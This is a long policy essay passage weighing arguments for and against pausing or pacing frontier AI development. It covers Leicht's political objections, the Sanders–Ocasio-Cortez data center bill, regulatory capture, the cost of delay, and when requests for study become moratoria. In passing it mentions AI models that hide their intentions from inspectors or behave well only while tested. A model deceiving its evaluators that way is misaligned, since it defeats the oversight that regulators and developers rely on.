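Soares compared the opening to an announcement by engineers that a bridge could lead to much better commutes, when they feared it might collapse. Engineers with that fear would close the bridge first. Soares would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this version but thought the word "stop" would have led many people not to sign.

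The disagreement is partly about what a public statement is for. Soares wanted the people who know most about the danger to describe it candidly, so that the public and politicians would react in proportion. Mowshowitz wanted as many influential people as possible to agree on a useful next step. The number of signatures supports Mowshowitz's view that mild wording can build a coalition, but a coalition that agreed only to prepare may split when someone proposes using the tools. Soares's bridge comparison assumes that the danger is already clear enough to justify closing the bridge, and many of the signatories say they do not yet know whether it is.

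## The case against any pause

Soares would halt frontier AI development before anyone takes it further. Some opponents of a pause agree with him that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but expect a pause to make matters worse. They argue that a pause is too vague to be a policy, that legislators would pass a worse version than its designers intended, that enforcement would concentrate power or never end, and that the rules would favour the largest companies. They also argue that delay would slow medical progress and economic growth.

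### Too vague to be a policy

In 2023 Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, criticised the open letter's request as too vague to carry out. Developers need to know in advance whether a planned training run is legal. They can't tell from "more powerful than GPT-4" without a compute figure, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A rule without a clear boundary could also restrict harmless AI research at companies and universities, or let every developer claim that it applied to somebody else.

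Critics made the same objection to later requests. A commentary from the National University of Singapore describes Anthropic's June 2026 statement as a call for a pause "with no exit criteria". Its author accepts that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or redirect it, but complains that Anthropic has an aspiration but no plan. Dwarkesh Patel responded to Sanders's demand for an immediate pause by asking "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He thought a halt could even raise the risk of an AI takeover.

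Some pause proposals are vague, but drafters can correct that. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Hendrycks listed which work would stop, which would be exempt and what companies should do in the meantime. It is harder to specify when a pause should end, because a scientific condition for resuming needs somebody with the authority to say that developers have met it. The NUS criticism fits the 2023 letter better than Anthropic's statement, which asked only for the option to pause and listed the conditions for lifting a pause among the questions to study.

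### The version that would pass

In his March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a political argument against even a well-drafted pause. He addresses readers who care mainly about catastrophic risks. He accepts that a government could stop frontier AI, at a high cost, by shutting down the data centers it depends on, but he argues that Congress would enact the wrong kind of pause.

Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Hardware shortages limit how suddenly capabilities can jump, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that a large shock could end all three conditions, so he would rather correct the present course than risk what might replace it.

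In Leicht's account, support for a pause comes from the left and right wings of American politics, including Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley. These supporters worry about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth and the power of technology companies. Leicht doubts that they could get 60 votes in the Senate, since their earlier joint causes, such as a cap on credit card interest rates, mostly failed. But he is more worried about what would happen if they succeeded.

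Such a coalition can block a bill, as it did when Congress tried to override state AI laws, because its members only have to agree to oppose it. To write a law, they have to bargain over details. Leicht expects the people worried about catastrophe to lose most of the trade-offs, because they have a smaller lobby than people worried about jobs or electricity bills. They might get a pause without a ban on chip exports, or limits on deployment without limits on what companies do internally. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take far longer to negotiate than a domestic law, so Leicht expects them to pass the domestic part and promise to deal with the rest later. He argues that a pause without the treaty would be worse than no pause, because development would move abroad.

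Let q be the chance that a successful campaign produces a pause with a working treaty, G the benefit of that outcome, and L the harm done by a domestic stop without one. The campaign is worthwhile only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, so q must exceed L/(G + L). That threshold is 50 per cent if the domestic stop would do as much harm as the treaty pause would do good, and about 9 per cent if it would do a tenth as much. Leicht thinks that q is small and L is large.

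### The data center bill

Leicht's example is the bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced on 25 March 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

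The U.S. Senate text would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data center. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The ban would last until Congress had passed laws that expressly ended it and that ensured the following:

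- The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves those that are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and new policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and local communities can reject them.

The bill would also forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. This export ban has no end date, so it would outlast the construction ban. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the export ban would probably cover American allies at first.

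The bill's opening pages quote the 2023 open letter and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But the bill sets no limit on training, so a company could train any model it liked in its existing data centers and use it internally without approval. Most of the conditions for ending the moratorium concern workers, household bills and neighbourhoods, and the moratorium would stay in force if Congress failed to agree on any one of them. The bill also contains no treaty, and Leicht objects that export controls cannot stop supply chains from moving over time or other countries from pooling the chips they already have.

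The bill therefore matches much of Leicht's description, but it includes the export ban that he expected safety advocates to lose in the bargaining.

### Replies to Leicht

Supporters of a pause object that Leicht treats it as a random change in the conditions under which AI is developed, when its purpose is to give people time to improve those conditions. He has since answered that a pause would scare away the investors who pay for today's data centers. He argues that other people would still want advanced AI and would look for ways to build it that need fewer chips and attract less attention.

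They also expect American security officials to resist a stop that bound only the United States, leading the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht considers this too convenient, because it requires officials strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years while they negotiate, but not strong or interested enough to kill it.

Some supporters would welcome even the data center bill, because they think any delay helps if the alternative is extinction. For them L is negative and Leicht's calculation does not apply. They add that a movement against AI is growing anyway, so people worried about catastrophe should join it and try to steer it. Leicht agrees that the movement will grow, but thinks people who joined for this reason would gain too little influence to fix the details and would damage their own cause by associating with it.

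Events since March have gone partly against Leicht's forecast. Sanders's September bill covers development inside companies, which Leicht expected a broad coalition to give up. When Casar looked for Republican votes in November, he proposed narrowing that bill to recursive self-improvement, a concern of safety researchers, rather than to jobs or electricity. Leicht had also written that no moderates were offering a gentler version of the pause, and that centrist Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected its premise. But by autumn, Senate negotiators had drafted a bill to let the government block unsafe models. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hendrycks's view that the midterm elections have made it possible to discuss a pause openly in Washington. Leicht's main prediction, about what Congress would enact, is still untested because Congress has enacted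 none of these proposals.

### Enforcement that concentrates power or never ends

Several opponents in the September 2023 debate feared that a pause would last too long. Legislators could write one without an end date, keep extending a temporary one, or set a safety standard nobody could meet. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. New nuclear plants remain legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has been almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening their requirements.

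An AI pause might be especially hard to lift. Developers would have to show that a stronger model was safe, but people most fear a model that hides its intentions from inspectors. Compute overhang would also grow during the pause, so resuming would look more dangerous the longer governments waited.

A long pause would need ever stricter enforcement, because training gets cheaper. In 2023, 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, cost roughly $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect in about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that period. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result had been halving about every nine months. If both trends continued, the tenfold price increase would be offset in about two years, though a pause would slow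 research on algorithms.

Regulators would then have to watch smaller and smaller projects, and perhaps restrict the publication of research. Opponents concluded that only something close to a world government could sustain a pause for decades. Such a government might become a permanent tyranny, which they regard as an existential catastrophe in itself. Max Hodak made a shorter version of this objection in his remark about a surveillance state. Leicht credits Dean Ball with arguing that even a pause by the United States alone would do unacceptable damage to Americans' rights and liberties.

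How much surveillance a pause needs depends on its length and on what it covers. Leicht himself points out that frontier AI depends on enormous data centers and a long supply chain, so inspectors could begin with a fairly small number of sites. The argument that enforcement would require a police state applies to a ban that lasts until an ordinary laboratory could train a dangerous model. A one-year pause on the largest training runs would end well before then.

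Others reply that governments would probably abandon a pause before submitting to a world police state, so calling for a pause might add little to the risk of tyranny. Opponents respond that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies, so repressive government is not a remote possibility. Manheim proposed bans with no end date and compared them to a ban on nuclear tests that still allows laboratory research.

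Some opponents argue that a weak pause would fail and a strong one would lead to tyranny. This argument rules out every pause only if no pause could be strong enough to work without leading to tyranny. The argument also depends on how dangerous AI is. At least one of the 2023 critics conceded that a global police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think the evidence showed that it was.

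### Rules that favour the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan. He argues that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models would have to pay repeatedly.

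A fixed compliance cost would burden a start-up more than a large developer. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). If compliance cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Sacks also predicts long queues of models waiting for approval at what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He thinks China would not accept the same constraints, and that AI is too powerful to put in a few hands.

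Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Under such a rule, the start-up above would pay nothing. Kahn agrees with Amodei on regulation and compares AI to the restaurant business. Food safety rules probably suit large chains better than small restaurants, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules.

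Whether a pause would protect the leading companies depends largely on where governments set the limit. If it were just above the strongest existing models, rivals could keep training until they caught up. A low limit could protect the leaders, as Sacks fears. If companies could keep selling models they had trained before the pause, as Hendrycks proposes, newcomers could not legally build anything as good.

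Sacks does not object to companies stopping voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told them in September to go ahead and stop, since the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or replacing product liability with an approval process. His advice is hard to follow, because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

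Product liability makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat stand-alone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove carelessness. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage they could afford to pay for. It is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue, which is the danger that pause advocates want to prevent.

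Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion of Anthropic's motives but wants more regulation. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise the plan if it got in the way. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that evaluators earning a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk would soon apply for one. If evaluators' salaries matched those of Anthropic's staff, he argues, they would depend on people who had invested in Anthropic. He wants governments to write and enforce the rules, beginning with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which he thinks should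 make stronger use of its existing powers. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Karpf's argument counts against a pause that companies design and supervise, but not against one that a government imposes. It has some support from what happened after the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws or real enforcement.

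### The cost of delay

If AI can cure diseases and replace scarce labour, every year of delay means more deaths and lower incomes. Published attempts to weigh these losses against the risk of extinction reach very different conclusions, mostly because they count different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the welfare of all future generations and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. The economist Chad Jones found that people might accept a surprisingly high risk for the economic growth and longer lives AI could bring.

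About 60 million people die each year. If stronger AI would halve that number, a very optimistic assumption, a pause that delayed the improvement by one year would result in 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the pause would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by almost 4 points.

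Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent would therefore support a one-year pause that removed a twentieth of that risk, but would support a ten-year pause only if it removed more than a third. Including future generations in the calculation would strengthen the case for a pause, while including lost income would weaken it. It is harder to estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk. Opponents doubt that the reduction would be large, partly because researchers who can study only weak models may learn little about aligning strong ones.

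The assumption about medicine is also generous to the opponents. Kahn reports that Amodei has conceded that AI companies have not yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world". Hendrycks said on the DealBook panel that the frontier companies other than Google put few people on healthcare, some one or none, because their revenue comes from programming. Most pause proposals would exempt specialised medical systems, and Irving expects existing general models to bring large gains for years. The loss from a pause would be greatest if only stronger general-purpose models could make the important discoveries.

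### Which objections apply to slowing and to study

| Objection | Slowing development | Study while development continues |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague | Applies more strongly, since supporters have not settled what "slower" means | Applies to programmes with no end date, though nobody has to stop work in the meantime |
| The wrong version passes | Applies in part: a diluted speed limit would gain less time, but give companies little reason to move abroad | Barely applies, because even a weak reporting rule produces some information |
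| Power and permanence | Applies in part: regulators need lasting access to companies' internal work | Barely applies unless inspectors can also forbid training |
| Favours large companies | Applies strongly, because audits and waiting periods need permanent compliance staff | Applies to testing bodies that the companies fund |
| Cost of delay | Applies in proportion to the slowdown | Does not apply unless approval has to wait for the results |

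Sacks's objection about fixed costs is stronger against pacing than against a simple stop on the largest training runs, because a stop requires little paperwork from anyone who isn't planning such a run. Anyone who opposes a pause mainly because of regulatory capture should therefore like Amodei's plan even less. But the fears about tyranny and lost medical progress are good reasons to prefer pacing or study to a long halt.

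### Leicht's alternative

Leicht proposes that governments begin with procedural rules at state, federal and international level, covering transparency, safety reporting, industry coordination and whistleblower protection. Governments would hire enough capable staff to use the information. They would then help create a closely supervised market of independent auditors, who would check whether companies kept their promises. Once auditors had shown which problems remained, legislators would pass narrow laws to correct them.

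He thinks governments could carry out the plan within months to years and are only slightly behind schedule. He sees the greatest threat as a fight over AI in the presidential primaries, which would force careful policies to compete with popular ones.

The first two steps are what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, and they would produce evidence useful to both supporters and opponents of a pause. Leicht deliberately leaves the third step almost empty because he thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology to choose the right measures. He also denies that a serious danger always calls for dramatic action. Amodei's power to block a training run could be one measure for the third step, since it would stop one company's model while letting the rest of the industry continue.

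Critics reply that one purpose of auditing is to discover whether a model is too dangerous to build. If auditors concluded that no narrow law would be enough, legislators would have to decide whether to impose a general stop, which is the choice Leicht wants to avoid. They would have more evidence by then, but models would be stronger and there would be less time to act. Leicht does not describe what they should do in that case.

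## When a demand for study becomes a moratorium

Leicht proposes that governments gather evidence while companies keep training models. If developers instead had to wait for the findings, their work would stop for as long as the investigation lasted, and permanently if it never finished. Some of the best-known requests since 2023 do not make clear whether development should wait, and people who signed the same text have disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban.

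### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on building superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it. They also require "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

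Stuart Russell, another signatory, said in the Institute's announcement (Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. But in the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it".

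Many others used Tegmark's word or a similar one. Bloomberg used "ban" in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* refers to a "Superintelligence Moratorium". A scientist who signed the statement wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban", unlike the temporary pause requested in 2023.

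Russell's description would fit many ordinary safety rules. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown regulators that the medicine is safe, and few people would call that a moratorium. But drug companies know what evidence to submit, and regulators regularly approve drugs. Nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe, and the signatories did not say who would judge it. Until somebody settles both points, Russell's requirement stops a developer just as a ban would.

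Dean Ball, who later signed the July 2026 statement from AI company employees, called the 2025 statement "counterproductive and silly", according to the Marketing AI Institute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces part of the argument that followed, in which Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was concerned about the condition "until proven safe" because he did not understand how existing research could proceed under it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

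Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. A ban with a scientific condition needs somebody to decide which experiments may go ahead and when the evidence is good enough. A permanent ban sounds stricter than a temporary one, but someone can call for it without designing an institution to make those decisions.

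Supporters replied that a public statement does not have to settle such details. Tegmark said that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The difference matters because an inspector can recognise a child in a factory, but nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

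For the same reason, it is unclear how much work would have to stop today. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, thinks it covers only projects that might plausibly produce a superintelligence. He argued that the statement's loudest critics did not expect any such project for years, so on their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. However, MIRI's researchers designed their draft treaty to carry out the same statement, and its low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would halt frontier training worldwide.

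The Institute adds to the uncertainty by using two definitions. The statement concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement uses "most", a level that developers would reach sooner.

Public buy-in is also hard to establish, because the signatories did not say how anyone would measure it. In a poll the Institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" appears to come from the 5 per cent figure, but people can oppose unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any technology, from fire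 to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

### Tegmark's remark that standards "will naturally cause the pause"

In 2023, Tegmark explained how a demand for safety standards could stop development. He told the Guardian that developers should pause work on models more powerful than the existing ones until those models could meet agreed safety standards, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. He added, "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause."

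Tegmark described the idea more fully in an interview with the news site Semafor, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. A company that needed longer to show that its model was safe would have to wait longer. Albergotti objected that a model has to be built before it can be tested. Tegmark replied that governments regulate dangerous research on viruses as well as finished drugs, and could treat AI the same way.

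This is a de facto moratorium, in which developers must stop because they cannot get a required approval, even though no rule orders a stop. Tegmark openly said he expected this effect, and he saw it as a benefit because he thought companies would spend more on safety in order to resume.

But agreed standards cause a pause only if they are compulsory, they apply before or during training, and at least some planned models fall short of them. The companies' voluntary safety frameworks did not stop the industry from training stronger models, largely because each company had set its own thresholds.

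### Three questions

To find out whether a request for study would also impose a moratorium, a reader can ask three questions about it:

1. What may developers do while the safety question is open?
2. What ends the restriction, and who decides?
3. Could the study fail to finish, or could the standard prove impossible to meet?

If developers may carry on as before, the request is not for a moratorium, however alarming its language. If they have to stop, the answers to the second and third questions show how long the moratorium could last. The table gives the results of this test for six proposals.

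| Proposal | What developers may do in the meantime | What ends the restriction, and who decides | Could it last indefinitely? | Is it a moratorium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Anything except train systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months have passed; nobody is named to decide | Yes, if developers have to meet the letter's safety standard first | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Anything except develop superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support; nobody is named to decide | Yes, if either is missing | Yes for superintelligence; for current work, only if regulators set a low limit |
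| Failed-test rule | Train until a model fails | The developer meets a safety threshold; the company, an auditor or a regulator decides | Yes, if nobody can make the model safe enough | Only after a failed test |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Train, but not use a much stronger new model to improve the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days pass; an agency can extend the wait | Only if the agency keeps extending it | No |
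| Hassabis's review, July 2026 | Train models and use them internally | The review ends; at the compulsory stage, the model has to pass | Not at the voluntary stage; later, yes, for a model that cannot pass | No at first; later it could become one on releases |
| AI employees' statement, July 2026 | Anything | There is no restriction to end | The research could fail, but nobody would have to wait for it | No |

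The default rule stays in force until the study is finished. Under the July 2026 request, every company remains free to continue if researchers never find a way to pace AI development, whereas the 2025 prohibition lasts forever if scientists never agree that superintelligence is safe. People who expect the research to be slow or inconclusive therefore have good reason to argue mainly about which rule applies in the meantime.

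A simple calculation shows how much the third question can matter. Let s be the chance that developers can ever meet the standard. If they can, let h be the chance that they meet it in a given year, if they haven't already. The probability that the restriction is still in force after n years is (1 − s) + s(1 − h)ⁿ. If s is 80 per cent and h is 20 per cent, the probability is about 46 per cent after five years, 29 per cent after ten and 21 per cent after twenty. It never falls below 20 per cent, which is the chance that nobody can meet the standard. A restriction with a fixed end date would avoid this problem, but it might end before anyone had made the technology safe.

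A supporter of the 2025 statement could say that if nobody can ever build superintelligence safely, a permanent ban is the right result. An opponent could say that a standard nobody can ever meet is too strict. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other technologies. Developers are more likely to meet that standard, but somebody then has to choose the acceptable level.

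The effect of a rule that stops developers only after a failed test also depends on who can change the rule. A company that can repeal its own rule can end or avoid the restriction without meeting any standard. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 after its own evaluation, the first time a major lab had voluntarily held back a model over cyber risk, according to The Next Web (2026). That same month, Senator Sanders quoted the companies' promises to pause, including a 2023 commitment that Anthropic had withdrawn in February, as The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies Pause AI Development in the Interest of Humanity* reports.

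### Approval under a standard that does not exist

Suppose Congress passed a law that didn't mention a pause but required developers to get a safety certificate from a new agency before training any model stronger than the existing ones. The agency would also have to write the standard for granting certificates. The day after the law passed, no developer could get a certificate, because there would be no standard to apply and probably no staff to apply it.

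In the University of Florida's *Weighing the great AI pause*, Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering, said that Congress can take five years or more to create a new regulatory framework, and that getting regulations in place can then take another five to seven. Even if Congress had already acted, her estimate would put the first certificates between 2032 and 2034. Until then, it would be illegal to train any stronger model, even though the law contained no ban and everyone involved might be acting in good faith.

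The wait could be longer if the standard required something nobody could demonstrate. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July 2026 statement as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. If the agency insisted on a test of whether good behavior will last, it would have to refuse every application. It could begin granting certificates if it accepted tests of current behavior, but these would give little protection against a model that behaved well only during testing.

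Legislators could avoid an unintended ban by changing a few words. The table compares four versions of the same law.

| What the law requires | What developers may do before there is a standard |
|---|---|
| A certificate from the first day | Train no stronger models |
| A certificate, starting six months after the agency publishes its standard | Train as before |
| Notice to the agency, which has 90 days to object | Train after 90 days, unless the agency objects |
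| A certificate from the first day, with temporary licences for supervised research | Train only under a licence |

Manheim's 2023 trigger law was designed to resemble the first version. Hassabis's plan follows the order of the second, making review compulsory only after the tests have proved effective. If nobody can devise good tests, companies remain free to release their models. A slow regulator cannot let a dangerous model through under the first version, or stop a safe one under the second.

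Banning training except by developers who can demonstrate safety has the same effect as requiring approval before training, if the developer has to provide the same evidence to the same authority. Advocates sometimes distinguish the two rules, but under both, training is illegal until the authority agrees.

Evans preferred something close to the fourth version. In her account, supporters of a moratorium assume that the unknown risks are very serious and that people can learn to deal with them during the moratorium. She questioned the second assumption because researchers may discover many of the risks only by developing the technology further. She also doubted that the people most likely to misuse the technology would comply. In medicine and environmental protection, governments often handle unknown risks by licensing individual research projects, with conditions designed to produce knowledge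 about those risks. At the other extreme, a government can presume that a technology is safe until it causes harm. Evans considered this riskier because the harm may already have happened by the time the government responds.

Licensed research would partly answer Ball's objection, since some work could proceed before anyone had demonstrated safety. But the licensing agency would still need a rule for deciding which experiments were safe enough to allow. If it was too cautious to license any large training run, there would again be a de facto moratorium.

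The export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how a company can be kept from offering a product without knowing what would satisfy the authorities. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate without a published list of requirements. The order restricted access rather than training, and the dispute ended fairly quickly.

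Amodei's June plan could have caused a similar problem. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he also wrote that governments and industry still had to set standards for the independent evaluators. The missing standards would cause little delay if a company could release its model unless the government objected, but a company that needed a favourable evaluation first would have to wait until there were qualified evaluators.

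### Why experts signed the 2023 letter

The three questions apply to the wording of a request, but people may sign for reasons of their own. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the open letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (a response rate of about 26 per cent) and interviewed 21 people. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, and the interviewees came from five continents.

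Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, neither expected nor hoped for one, and did not believe any other signatory had expected one. Several respondents rejected large parts of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

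Most respondents were not mainly concerned about the catastrophe described in parts of the letter either. They also worried about misinformation, unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. But everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that programmers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with advanced AI they might have only one chance to get it right.

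Most respondents wanted to influence a particular audience:

- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious while their rivals were racing.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would.
- **The public.** Some respondents mainly wanted people outside the field to pay attention.

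Tegmark gave a similar account of his motives, telling Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. My Thai, a computer scientist on the University of Florida panel, concluded that the letter was "not actually calling for a pause itself", since six months was obviously too short for such a complex goal.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course and acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. They contacted only signatories, and those who replied may have had more complicated views than those who did not. The interviews still give strong reason not to treat every signature as support for the whole policy.

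They do not change what the letter requested, though. A government that carried out the request would have stopped the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, whatever Vardi or Perilli hoped for. Mowshowitz calls the letter "absolutely, 100%" a call to restrain the development of further frontier models in advance. He did not sign it but was glad it existed, a reaction he now considers a mistake. He writes that opponents used the letter for years to claim that anyone worried about AI must want an immediate pause.

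### Does "pace" mean "pause"?

The same dispute arose again when employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They requested tools for pacing and left every company free to continue in the meantime, but many readers took the statement as a request to slow down or stop.

News reports often put the slowdown first and the condition second. The headline of Nolan's Fortune article refers to an "AI slowdown plan", but Nolan writes in the first sentence that the tools would be for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", as if the two were much the same.

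When Sanders (2026) demanded an immediate pause in August, he wrote that the companies' own top scientists had called for "a safety mechanism—a pause button". That is a fairly accurate description of their request, except that "pause" is stronger than "pace". But Sanders quoted only the signatories' warning about losing control of AI and left out the sentence containing the request, which was for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause.

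The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied to Sanders that developers should learn from the Hugging Face incident by improving their test environments, "not pause development". It argued that a pause would make defenders lose their technological lead and eventually let attackers catch up. Many signatories of the July statement could agree with this reply to Sanders's demand.

*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), from The AI Daily Brief, collects reactions from other opponents, who attacked the statement itself. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, saw a call for a "global AI gatekeeper" that would limit the whole industry without constraining China. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop their own work. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced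 themselves. These objections assume that somebody would use the tools in a particular way. They are reasonable predictions about what might follow, but the signatories had not requested those outcomes.

Ball rejected comparisons with earlier campaigns, saying the 2026 statement was not "Pause AI 2.0". He compared it to preparing for a storm that has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. He signed it but opposed the 2025 statement, which would have made developers wait for proof of safety. These positions are consistent under the three-question test because the 2026 statement would not make developers wait for anything.

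The OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy also signed, and promised to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed". The third question is meant to identify this danger. A developer could keep meeting requirements without ever receiving permission, and the government would never have to announce a ban. The July statement creates no such requirements, but the tools it calls for could make them easier to enforce.

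Opponents had some reason for suspicion, because some signatories wanted more than preparation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who posts as roon said he would press a magic button for a global slowdown that day if there were one. Sam Altman, whose company helped shape the wording, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". The signatories agreed on a text that asked for neither a pause nor a slowdown, but some of them individually wanted one or the other.

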